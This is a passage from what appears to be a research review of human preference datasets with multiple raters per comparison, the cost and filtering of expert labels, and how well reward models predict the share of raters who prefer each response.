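One could write a refusal for each conversation to serve as the missing second response, then compute the reward model's probability that the chatbot's reply is preferred to the refusal. But the raters never compared the two, and someone who considers both safe could prefer either. A categorical model trained on the shares of "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" does not require converting safety ratings into preferences. Testing it would show whether the shares are predictable from the text, but not whether an existing reward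 model already captures them.

### PRISM has one rater per item

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts and were asked to hold two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies to rate at each turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

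In PRISM, only the participant who held a conversation rated its replies, so the dataset has many raters overall but only one per item and cannot be used to test per-item distributions. For this reason, Jha (2026) had to leave PRISM out of *Whose Gold?*, a study of how preference labels differ between groups of raters.

Some participants asked the same question. Kirk and colleagues found seven religious and seven irreligious people who had asked, in effect, "Does God exist?", and they report that preferences differed even among people with such similar prompts. But these 14 people did not all compare the same responses. If the software picked four of the 21 models evenly at random, any given pair of models would appear in only about 3% of opening turns, so the expected number of these 14 people who saw that pair is 0.4. The same model can also word its answer differently each time.

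PRISM supports tests that need only one label per item. An evaluator can turn each participant's ratings into choices between pairs of replies, then check a reward model's calibration or compare two reward models by squared error. The four opening replies yield six pairs, but all six come from one person, so standard errors should be clustered by participant. Comparing replies within a participant also avoids assuming that a score of 80 means the same thing to different people.

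The evaluator can repeat these tests for different groups and topics, since preferences seem to vary considerably between them. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Participants chose their own topics, so these gaps can reflect what they asked about as well as what they preferred. PRISM also links ratings to a survey of each participant's background and stated preferences, so the evaluator can test predictions about a particular person. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM for this kind of personalisation.

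In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice in an opening turn. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but the 45% is weak evidence for it because each item had one rater. The figure would be the same if everyone agreed on the best reply in every set and this model wrote it 45% of the time.

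Per-item shares for PRISM require new labels. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) collected such labels in *Beyond the Binary* for 25 PRISM pairs and 125 pairs from five other datasets. Three annotators guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers averaged the guesses. These averages can take many more values than the vote share of three people, but they measure the annotators' beliefs about other people's preferences. If all three underestimate the support for an answer, averaging won't correct the error.

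### Several raters per comparison

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset consists mostly of real users' prompts, with two responses each. Three to five raters scored every response on a five-step scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Halpern and colleagues report an average of 3.5 raters. They also list 21,000 pairs for about 11,000 prompts, but each prompt has only one pair of responses, so 21,000 is probably the number of responses. Fang and colleagues obtained about 9,000 comparisons from the dataset.

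Jha describes HelpSteer2 as containing only aggregated scores, which is true of the original release. Wang, He and colleagues use a version called HelpSteer2-Disagreements that has the individual ratings. These ratings allow two kinds of test. One compares predicted and observed ratings of a single response, for which Wasserstein distance is suitable. The other treats each rater's higher-scored response as a vote, which requires knowing which two ratings came from the same person.

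With so few ratings, the shape of a distribution is hard to see. Wang, He and colleagues look for separated clusters of ratings as a sign of structured disagreement. Suppose the true distribution has a single peak, with shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% for the five ratings. Three random raters would still leave a gap between their ratings, such as two 4s and a 2, about 40% of the time. A gap in the ratings of an individual response is therefore poor evidence of structured disagreement.

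The Reddit TL;DR dataset has fewer comparisons with repeated labels, but more raters on each. OpenAI had people read a Reddit post and choose the better of two summaries. Most comparisons have one label, but Halpern and colleagues kept the 3,217 that have at least two, which average 7.56 labels each. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows how much agreement can differ between comparisons. One pair of summaries split 22 raters 11 to 11, and another got a unanimous vote from 22. TL;DR provides the most direct test of q among these human datasets because raters chose between exactly two responses. The number of labels varies, so the correction to the squared error should use each comparison's own n.

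Gooding and Mansoor also cite a 72% agreement rate between raters across the whole dataset. The noise ceiling for squared error against single labels is half the 28% disagreement rate, or 0.14. If p were the same for every comparison, it would be about 0.83.

When the researchers compared summaries themselves, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest type of comparison and 80% of the easiest. After discussion, they agreed on about 95%, so labels recorded at that point would hide most of the original disagreement.

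Among newer datasets, Fang and colleagues list HelpSteer3, from which they took about 20,000 comparisons with several labels each.

### Community Alignment: one choice out of four

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each choice, a rater picked the best of four responses. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among the same four responses. Raters wrote their own messages after the first turn, so each item in later turns has one rater, as in PRISM.

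The paper calls this the first preference dataset in which several raters share a prompt, but MultiPref appeared a year earlier, and the Reddit repeats are even older. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons.

The natural test compares the share of raters who chose each response with the share a reward model predicts. Under the Plackett–Luce model, scores of 1.0, 0.3, 0.7 and −0.4 for responses A to D give predicted shares of about 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%. If ten raters split 4, 2, 3 and 1, their votes would match these rounded shares.

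*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) instead expands each choice into three pairs, setting the chosen response against each of the others, so the 3,144 choices in its English subset become 9,432 pairs. The pairs suit standard reward models, but they don't give the share of raters who prefer one response to another. In the example, four raters chose A and two chose B, which suggests that 67% prefer A to B. The four who chose C or D didn't say which of A and B they preferred, so the actual share among all ten could be anything from 40% to 80%. The 67% figure is right only if those four would split in the same proportion, as Plackett–Luce assumes.

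Raters probably disagree more about these responses than about ordinary ones, because the researchers deliberately made the responses different. For each opening prompt, they had a model write three responses together that represented diverse values, and they added one ordinary response. They did this because independently generated responses were too similar. On a set of everyday prompts, only 15% of groups of four independently generated responses included one reflecting traditional values. Asking a model for diverse responses raised this to 60%. The label distribution for an ordinary comparison can therefore show agreement because neither response offers what a minority wanted.

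The same paper describes a separate survey in which 15,000 people each chose among four responses to 20 of 60 prompts. Each prompt received about 5,000 choices, so the standard error of a 70% share is below one percentage point. But 60 prompts are too few to test a reward model across many topics.

### PersonalLLM: votes from models

PersonalLLM's raters are reward models, not people. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, ten reward models trained for different objectives scored responses from language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In each of 263,256 comparisons, the response that a reward model scored higher counts as its vote.

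Matching these votes is not evidence that a reward model matches people. All ten reward models might favour longer answers, and a new model could score well by doing the same. But if the population is defined as just these ten models, there is no error from sampling raters, and the vote share p̂ equals p exactly. A developer can therefore use the dataset to check whether a training method recovers a known distribution.

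### ChaosNLI and how to rehearse an expert test

ChaosNLI was an early example of how to measure whole label distributions, though it contains no preferences between AI responses. Nie and colleagues collected 100 crowd labels for each of 4,645 items. In 1,532 of these, raters chose between two explanations of a story, which is close to the format of a preference comparison. In the other 3,113, they judged whether a statement follows from a text.

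The extra labels often changed the majority. In the two groups of items about whether a statement follows, the majority of 100 differed from the original majority of five in 25% and 32% of cases, respectively. One item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether she is listening to music. Three of the first five raters said this definitely followed, but 93 of the next 100 said it was neither definitely true nor definitely false. Such reversals are unusually common here because Nie and colleagues selected these items for low agreement.

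The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they could not use agreement between raters as a quality check. Instead, they made about 10% of the work items on which more than 95% of earlier raters had agreed, and blocked anyone whose accuracy on those items fell below 75%. A project with experts could likewise include some questions with settled answers and check accuracy only on those. Raters earned up to $0.50 for ten labels, which is low by professional standards, so all 464,500 labels cost at most about $23,000.

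An evaluator can also use a dataset with 100 labels per item to try out a test that will have only two. The evaluator draws two labels at random from each item, computes the corrected squared error, and compares it with the result from all 100. Repeating the draw many times shows how much a two-label estimate typically differs from the 100-label result when the disagreement is real. Aroyo and colleagues suggest resampling DICES for the same purpose. This trial can reveal errors in the method, but it can't show how much specialists disagree.

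### Which dataset permits which test

| Dataset | What was rated | Raters | Scale | Raters per item | Distributional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Last reply in 350 conversations | US public | No, Yes or Unsure on 16 questions | 104 after exclusions | Shares for each reply, if a score can be converted to a share |
| DICES-350, expert labels | The same replies | Trust-and-safety experts | Safety label | One label, verified by a pool of five | Calibration to the verified label, not the experts' shares |
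| DICES-990 | Last reply in 990 conversations | Public in the US and India | No, Yes or Unsure on 24 questions | 60 to 70 | As for DICES-350, also by country |
| PRISM | 68,371 replies | 1,500 participants | Slider, 1 to 100 | 1 | Calibration and average scores across people and topics |
| HelpSteer2 | Two responses per prompt | Paid annotators | Five steps, several attributes | 3 to 5 | Ratings of each response, or preference shares if ratings are linked by rater |
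| Reddit TL;DR repeats | 3,217 pairs of summaries | Paid labellers and researchers | A or B | 2 or more, 7.56 on average | Corrected squared error for q |
| Community Alignment | Sets of four responses | Paid annotators in five countries | Best of four | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | Shares choosing each response |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 pairs of responses | Ten reward models | Scores, converted to votes | 10 | Exact shares, but of models |
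| ChaosNLI | 4,645 language questions | Crowdworkers | Two or three labels | 100 | Any distance per item, and rehearsals with fewer labels |

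## Why expert preference data has so few labels per comparison

ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item because crowdworkers supplied them for about five cents each. Professionals cost far more, which partly explains the shortage of expert labels. Another reason is that several teams collected enough expert votes to study disagreement but spread them over thousands of different texts or kept only one answer per comparison.

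### What an expert judgment costs

For *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) hired ten licensed physicians to compare pairs of answers to medical questions. Each comparison took about 30 minutes because the physicians also checked both answers against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to that question. The physicians earned $4 per comparison, or about $8 an hour. The paper calls this well above the market rate for text annotation, though it would be very low pay for a physician in many countries.

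For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers, who made 1,530 pairwise judgments and gave 1,539 rubric scores on AI-written legal work such as closing checklists and outlines of briefs. Many of them worked for free, but the paper estimates that their time was worth about $48,500, assuming $1,000 an hour for lawyers from large firms and $125 for those who came through Snorkel AI, a data company. The work took 242 hours in total, so at these rates the large-firm lawyers must have worked only about 21 hours, yet they account for 43% of the value.

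The lawyers spent most of their time on rubric scores, which took a median of 4.7 minutes each, compared with 1.9 minutes for a pairwise judgment. If these medians reflect how the lawyers divided their time, the 1,530 pairwise judgments cost about $14,000 of the $48,500, or $9 each.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians spent 632 hours on 7,034 medical comparisons. At $24 an hour, this cost about $15,200.

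| Source | Expert time per comparison | Hourly rate | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | About 30 minutes, with rubric checks | $8 | $4 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 5.4 minutes over all physicians | $24 | $2.16 |
| Yang and colleagues, data-company lawyers | 1.9 minutes (median) | $125, imputed | $4 |
| Yang and colleagues, law-firm lawyers | 1.9 minutes (median) | $1,000, imputed | $32 |

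The rows involve different amounts of work. In ClinAlign, three physicians voted on each comparison and at least two reviewed a rubric for it. If the 632 hours cover all of this, each vote or review averaged about a minute.

Quick judgments may also be shallow. In half of the lawyers' comparisons, one text was at least 595 words longer than the other, which is more than most people read in two minutes, though the lawyers may have read some of the text earlier because each text appeared in two of a lawyer's comparisons. Yang and colleagues later had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, after replacing the lower-quality text in each pair with a new version longer than the higher-quality text. The share who preferred the higher-quality text fell from 70% to 44%. Length influenced the votes, but this doesn't prove a bias, because longer legal work can contain more useful analysis.

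A test set is affordable at these prices. Two labels on each of 1,000 comparisons would cost about $8,000 at ProMedical's rate, or $18,000 at $9 a label. Time is a tighter limit than money, because at 30 minutes per label, the ten ProMedical physicians would need 100 hours each.

Collecting even one physician label for each of 50,000 training comparisons would take 25,000 hours. For a training set of that size, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether the answers met each criterion, while physicians checked and corrected batches of 500 examples. As a result, the training set does not contain a physician's vote on every comparison.

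### Seventeen lawyers who read different texts

JudgmentBench has enough votes for a good study of disagreement, but almost no two lawyers judged the same pair of texts. For each of 30 legal tasks, a language model wrote 50 versions at each of three intended quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate. A lawyer saw one random version per level and compared all three pairs.

This gives 90 kinds of comparison, such as excellent against good on a particular task, with an average of 17 lawyers for each. But each kind has 2,500 (50 × 50) possible pairs of texts. If the versions were drawn independently, two lawyers would see the same pair only about five times on average in the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues report that this happened three times.

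The design suits the study's main question, whether lawyers can recover the intended order of quality. Using many versions prevents one unusually good or bad text from skewing the result. But the dataset is nearly useless for measuring p, because almost every pair has only one label.

Using five fixed sets of three texts per task, instead of 50 versions per level, would have served both purposes. The same 1,530 judgments would then have covered 450 comparisons with an average of 3.4 lawyers each, which is within the range of two to five labels suggested earlier.

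The paper reports that two lawyers judging the same kind of comparison favoured the same quality level 55.3% of the time. Independent votes would agree about as often if each had a 67% chance of going to the higher level, as the lawyers' votes did overall. Because the lawyers had read different texts, this low agreement doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed strongly. They might have been unanimous about every pair, with the text meant to be weaker actually being better in a third of them. This is the same ambiguity as between the split and unanimous worlds, and resolving it requires several votes on the same pair.

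### How disagreement disappears before release

In other projects, several experts judge the same comparison, but the finished dataset keeps only one answer. Keeping one answer makes sense for developers who want a clean training signal or an answer key, but it removes the information needed to estimate p.

Lyu and colleagues collected three independent physician votes on each comparison and used the majority's choice as the consensus. The physicians split two to one on 44.8% of the comparisons, so about 3,150 of the 21,100 votes were for the losing answer. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to fit the winning answer, and physicians revised it until two of them accepted it. The final rubric may therefore include none of the dissenting physician's reasons.

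*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used majority voting when three general practitioners were uncertain about answers to questions on medical images. To show that the labels were reliable, the paper reports that at least two of the three agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases. But when three people choose between two answers, at least two must agree. To judge reliability, readers need to know how often all three agreed, and the paper reports only that they did for most of the six qualities they judged.

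*Adjudication.* In ProMedical, two physicians judged each comparison independently, and a third, senior physician settled any disagreement. Suppose 70% of physicians prefer A. The first two will both choose A 49% of the time, both choose B 9% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. If senior physicians have the same preferences as everyone else, about 78% of the final labels will favour A. If they always prefer A, it will be 91%, and if they always prefer B, 49%. The final label therefore depends heavily on who breaks ties, and it does not estimate the share of physicians who prefer A, even when the first two votes are a fair sample.

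*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a filtered set of 1,331 comparisons on Chinese legal tasks. Fixed rules or a language model first scored the responses. The researchers then kept only pairs in which the winner's score was at least 10% higher than the loser's and in the top half of all responses to the question, which excluded many close calls. One human annotator checked each remaining pair, and the researchers discarded it if the annotator disagreed with the automatic preference.

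An invented example shows what the last step does. Suppose that on 50 comparisons 90% of lawyers agree with the automatic preference, and on another 50 only half do. One randomly chosen lawyer checks each comparison:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with 90% agreement | 50 | 45 |
| Comparisons with 50% agreement | 50 | 25 |
| Share of lawyers who favour the automatic choice | 70% | 76% |
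| Share of recorded labels that favour it | 70% | 100% |

The filter removes half of the contested comparisons and makes the rest look unanimous. A second check, on the actual dataset, supports this. In a 5% sample, Huang and colleagues found that two annotators working independently agreed about 79% of the time when ties counted as an answer, and 84% when they did not.

A rubric can remove disagreement before experts compare any answers. The physicians in ProMedical reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, while those in ClinAlign, who chose between answers before any rubric existed, reached 0.47. The tasks and physicians differed, so the rubrics may not explain the whole gap. But it is easier to agree on whether an answer mentions a drug interaction than on how much it matters if the answer leaves one out.

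ProMedical also compares answers by a fixed order of criteria. The answer with fewer safety violations always wins. If they tie, the one with more of the essential content wins, and if they tie again, the one with extra merits such as empathy wins. A physician who would accept a minor violation for a much more complete answer cannot express that view. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on consensus limits the method in controversial areas of medicine where guidelines are ambiguous, which is where the spread of opinion matters most.

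For HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, and a response earns points for meeting them. The criteria are valuable evidence of what physicians look for, but here too, a score of 70% does not mean that 70% of physicians would prefer the response.

### A first estimate of disagreement among physicians

Even without the individual votes, ClinAlign's published figures give an estimate of how divided physicians are. If a share p of physicians prefers A, three independent physicians are unanimous with probability

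p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p)

The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the comparisons and split on the other 44.8%, so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.448 / 3, or about 0.149. Two randomly chosen physicians disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so they would disagree on about 30% of comparisons. If the majority were the same size on every comparison, the split would be 82 to 18.

The figure appears to cover all 7,034 comparisons. GPT-5.1 had selected them by topic from about 104,000, and the same number remained after the physicians voted, so the researchers did not drop the contested ones. Most of the comparisons came from ordinary chatbot users' questions, and the most common specialties among the physicians were surgery and internal medicine. Harder clinical questions or a different mix of specialties could produce more or less disagreement.

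The published statistics also don't fit a choice between two options. With two options, physicians who agree 70% of the time can have a three-rater kappa of at most about 0.40, but Lyu and colleagues report 0.47. A third option, such as a tie, could explain this. With a third option, the disagreement rate would still be 30% if every non-unanimous vote was two to one, as the paper states, but half that rate would no longer equal p(1 − p).

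If there were only two options, the noise ceiling for squared error against one physician's label would be 0.149, so even a perfect reward model would seem to miss by about 39 percentage points (the square root of 0.149). Against the vote share of three physicians, it would still seem to miss by about 22 points. If p were 0.82 everywhere, a reward model trained on the majority label of three physicians would learn a q of about 0.91, which implies about 9% dissent when the true rate is 18%.

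### Can crowdworkers stand in for experts?

ClinAlign also provides rare data on how expert and lay preferences differ. Its comparisons came with preference labels that mostly reflected general users' judgments. Individual physicians agreed with these labels only 60% to 64% of the time, while they agreed with each other about 70% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute this gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences.

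Another possibility is that users have similar preferences but are less consistent. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let x be the share of physicians who prefer A minus one half, and y the same quantity for users. Two physicians agree with probability ½ + 2x², and a physician and a user with probability ½ + 2xy. The agreement rates of 70% and about 62% therefore imply that x² averages 0.10 and xy averages 0.06. The average squared gap between the two groups is

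average of (x − y)² = 0.10 − 0.12 + average of y²

With one user label per comparison, the average of y² is unknown, but it must be at least 0.06² / 0.10, or 0.036. At that minimum, users lean the same way as physicians but less strongly, and the squared gap is 0.016, a typical gap of about 13 percentage points. If users agree with each other as often as physicians do, y² averages 0.10 and the typical gap is about 28 points.

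Some difference between the groups seems real under either explanation. Ties among the original labels would make the difference look larger, because a physician who had to choose an answer could not match a tie. The expert labels in DICES also suggest a real difference, since they often differ from the crowd's majority.

MultiPref could provide a better test, because two experts and two crowdworkers labelled each comparison. Let e₁ and e₂ be the experts' votes and c₁ and c₂ the crowdworkers', with 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for a tie. If all four people judge independently, the average of

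(e₁ − c₁)(e₂ − c₂)

estimates the average squared gap between the two groups' average votes. For a comparison on which 80% of experts and 60% of crowdworkers prefer A and nobody reports a tie, the expected value is 0.2², or 0.04. The inconsistency of individual raters cancels out, which is impossible in ClinAlign because it has only one lay label per comparison.

Because MultiPref has two expert labels per comparison, it is also one of the few preference datasets on which an evaluator can use the two-label estimator with experts as the target. The evaluator needs the individual labels and a record of which came from experts. MultiPref defines expertise broadly, so the result may not hold for practising physicians or lawyers.

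### Can language models stand in for experts?

Simulated experts cost even less. A developer can ask a language model to play a hundred cardiologists, or ask several models for a verdict, and get as many labels per comparison as they want. But it is unclear whether these labels have the same spread as labels from real experts.

JudgmentBench provides a partial test, because language models judged the same legal tasks as the lawyers. The table gives the share of judgments that favoured the text with the higher intended quality:

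| Judge | Share favouring the higher-quality text |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% |

Two of the models were much more consistent than the lawyers. If Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the lawyers, two votes on the same kind of comparison would agree at least 80% of the time, instead of 55%. A developer would conclude that lawyers largely agree about what good work is. Using GPT-5.4 instead would suggest the opposite, and the developer couldn't tell from the simulated votes which model was closer to real lawyers.

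GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the lawyers' rate, but it may not have judged the texts as they did. Yang and colleagues tried to predict each judge's choices from seven surface features, including word count, sentence length and the number of headings. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.67 for the lawyers, so the model's choices followed these features more closely. The higher-quality text was also the longer one in 99% of the original pairs, so a model that strongly preferred longer texts would appear to be very good at judging quality.

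These models were choosing the better text, not predicting how lawyers would divide. A prompt that asked for the share of lawyers who prefer each text might do better, but checking the predicted shares would still require several lawyers per comparison.

More simulated votes cannot correct a model's systematic errors. In ProMedical, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians on 93.2% of its judgments of individual criteria, but Geng and colleagues found that 64% of its errors were false reports of a violation. Asking the same model a hundred times would mostly repeat this error, and it would not add the opinions of physicians who disagree about the criteria themselves.

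LegalRewardBench is also a flawed test of simulated experts because, where a language model did the automatic scoring, it kept a comparison only if a human annotator agreed with that model. Other language models that score similarly will therefore match its labels more often than they would match lawyers' labels on an unfiltered set.

Model predictions can still save expert time when they supplement real votes, as in Lail's method, which counts a prediction as a few imaginary votes. Determining how many votes to count requires real expert labels, but fewer than labelling every item many times would.

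### What a dataset should release

Most of the missing information costs nothing extra to publish, because the project has already collected it:

- *Every individual vote, including ties and skipped items.* Skips matter because they change who is in the sample. Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise, and the skip rate ranged from zero to 22%. For the most skipped task, a summary of a credit agreement, the votes describe lawyers who felt competent to judge it.
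- *An anonymous identifier for each rater, with specialty and experience.* Identifiers allow evaluators to compute honest standard errors when a few people supplied many of the votes. Experience can matter too. Lawyers with four to seven years' practice favoured the higher-quality text 74% of the time, and those with at least 20 years did so 56% of the time. Only seven lawyers were in the senior group, so the difference may not generalise, but without the identifiers nobody could examine it.
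- *The votes from before any discussion or adjudication.* The final label can sit beside them in a separate field. A developer who wants one answer can use that field, and an evaluator who wants to estimate p can ignore it.
- *The comparisons that the project discarded, with the reason.* An evaluator could then tell how many contested cases a filter such as LegalRewardBench's removed.
- *The exact texts that each rater saw, and their order.* Two votes count as labels on the same comparison only if the texts were identical. In JudgmentBench, two lawyers could both judge "excellent against good" on the same task without having a single text in common.

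Privacy could be a concern when a panel has only one specialist of a certain kind. In that case the project can publish broader categories, such as "surgical" instead of the exact specialty, and keep the identifiers.

Lyu and colleagues plan to publish the dataset from ClinAlign. If it includes all three votes on each of the 7,034 comparisons, and p is about as lopsided on every comparison as the average suggests, the corrected squared error of a perfect reward model would have a standard error of about 0.001. A reward model that was typically off by 10 percentage points would have a squared error of 0.01, roughly ten times that standard error. An evaluator could therefore distinguish the two models with the votes, but not with only the majority labels.

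## How reward models have scored against observed distributions

Standard reward models give almost no indication of which comparisons their raters disagree on. Models trained to predict disagreement do modestly better. It is harder to judge how far either kind is from the true share p, because the published tests mostly rely on weak baselines, simulated raters or the votes of three to five people.

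### Recognising contested comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also tested two much larger public reward models, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on HelpSteer2. They used AUROC to measure how well each model identified comparisons on which some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. For models that give each response a single score, they counted a small difference between the two scores as a prediction of disagreement.

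| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.651 | 0.494 | | |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.638 | 0.400 | | |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated ratings | | | 0.669 | 0.488 |
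| Regression, all ratings | | | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, binary choices | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Categorical, ratings from 1 to 5 | | | 0.659 | 0.648 |

If the test comparisons resemble the full datasets, only about 55 of the 500 from MultiPref and 75 of the 500 from HelpSteer2 are contested in this sense, so the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.04. Most of the single-score results are consistent with guessing, but the AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.648 are clearly better. The categorical model's lead over the mean-variance model on HelpSteer2 could be due to chance.

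Nemotron's 0.400 is low enough to suggest that it tends to give larger score differences to contested comparisons than to others. The regression model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings shows a similar pattern. It predicted an average difference of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they were seriously divided and 0.86 where most of them reported a tie. The contested responses presumably differ in visible ways, such as length, and the model scores them far apart even if raters disagree about whether the difference is an improvement.

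Training on every rater's label made the Bradley–Terry model less overconfident but did not help it tell contested comparisons from the rest, because all its predictions moved towards an even split. On MultiPref comparisons where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the average q for the response the model scored higher was 0.79 after training on majority labels and 0.67 after training on all labels. For ties, the average fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

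The mean-variance model had two advantages over the single-score models. One is that its disagreement signal,

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

has an adjustable constant λ, which the researchers tuned on 500 other comparisons. Lower values indicate more disagreement. The other is that the model learned from graded labels, while the Bradley–Terry models learned only which response each rater preferred. With binary choices, the same type of model had an AUROC of 0.549 on MultiPref and an accuracy of 0.533, little better than a coin toss. But graded labels alone are not enough either, since the regression models had ratings from 1 to 5 and still scored below 0.49. The gain seems to require both graded labels and an output that can represent a spread.

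AUROC does not test the predicted shares, and two very different shares can produce the same signal here. If λ is 1, the signal is −0.8 both for a comparison with means 0.2 apart and standard deviations of 0.5 and for one with means 2 apart and standard deviations of 1.4. The model's q is 0.61 for the first comparison and 0.84 for the second.

Language models acting as judges were no better at flagging disagreement. Using a standard prompt that lets the judge declare a tie, Zhang and colleagues counted how often it named a winner:

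| Raters' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Serious disagreement | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The paper argues that an ideal judge would call a tie when people are divided. I think this is too strict a standard for a verdict, because a judge that names the winner of a 60/40 split has answered the question correctly. The result does show that one can't infer disagreement from how often a judge declares a tie, but it leaves open whether the judge could have predicted the split if asked what share of people preferred each response.

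In contested comparisons where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses refused, it chose the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help 77% of the time. A developer who chose to have a system refuse any request that anyone considers unsafe would therefore lose points for that policy.

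Zhang and colleagues used their categorical model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Among the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, they found 21 on which some systems complied and others refused, and eight that were open to several interpretations. The benchmark's judge preferred the compliant response in all 21. Finding divisive prompts is a plausible use for a distributional reward model, though one would also need to read a random sample of prompts to know how much the model improved the search.

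The diffusion reward model of Wang, He and colleagues detects disagreement about as well. They sorted its sampled rewards into the five HelpSteer2 ratings and called an output multimodal if the samples fell into separated regions. For helpfulness, 37.6% of outputs were multimodal where human ratings were at most one point apart, and 55.5% where they were at least two points apart. Used as a yes-or-no detector of disagreement, the multimodal label has an AUROC of (1 + 0.555 − 0.376) / 2, or about 0.59. The AUROC is only 0.63 even for responses that people rated both low and high. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues' results is rough because this task concerns ratings of one response. The model also often predicts separated ratings where the few available raters nearly agreed, as the 37.6% shows.

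Wang, He and colleagues found a more practical benefit in letting the model abstain. When they dropped the 30% of decisions with q closest to 0.5, accuracy on pairs from another benchmark rose from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. But this only measures how well q identifies the decisions where the model is likely to be wrong about the benchmark's label. A Bradley–Terry model can also abstain when its q is close to 0.5, so the improvement alone is not a reason to sample rewards.

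### Predicting the share who prefer A

An early attempt to compare q with a share used 150 pairs of responses, for which three annotators had guessed how ten people would vote. Padmakumar and colleagues compared the average guesses with the predictions of a small public reward model based on DeBERTa-V3. They divided the prompts into those with a single correct answer and those with several acceptable ones:

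| | Several acceptable answers (106 pairs) | One correct answer (44 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with guessed shares | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Average miss | 26 points | 16 points |

The model did worse where people have more reason to differ. The lower correlation alone would be weak evidence of this, since correlation can fall just because the guessed shares vary less, but the average error was also larger. The error is large enough that a constant prediction of 50/50 would do better unless the average guess on these pairs was more lopsided than 76 to 24.

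The researchers tried to reduce the error by having Llama-3 70B judge every training pair ten times. From these simulated votes they computed a margin m, which is 0 for a 5 to 5 split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Training then used the loss

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

where σ is the logistic function. A pair with a large margin needs a larger score difference to reach the same loss, so the model learns to separate clear cases more than contested ones. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and the average miss fell from 26 to 23 points. On prompts with one correct answer, both measures barely changed.

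The direction of the results is encouraging, but the loss is not minimized when q equals p. If 70% of raters prefer A and the simulated votes agree, m is 0.4, and with unlimited data the loss is lowest when q is about 0.74. If 90% prefer A, m is 0.8 and the best q is about 0.95. Training on real votes as soft labels would be better where they are available. The largest reported gain, from 0.47 to 0.66 on pairs from PRISM, rests on only 25 pairs. Since the target is the annotators' beliefs about other people, the experiment can't show whether the new predictions are closer to how people would actually vote.

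Halpern and colleagues instead used observed votes from four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, the Reddit TL;DR summaries and PersonalLLM. The "raters" in PersonalLLM are reward models. They built an ensemble of eight members, training each new member on the remaining error, the vote share minus the ensemble's current prediction.

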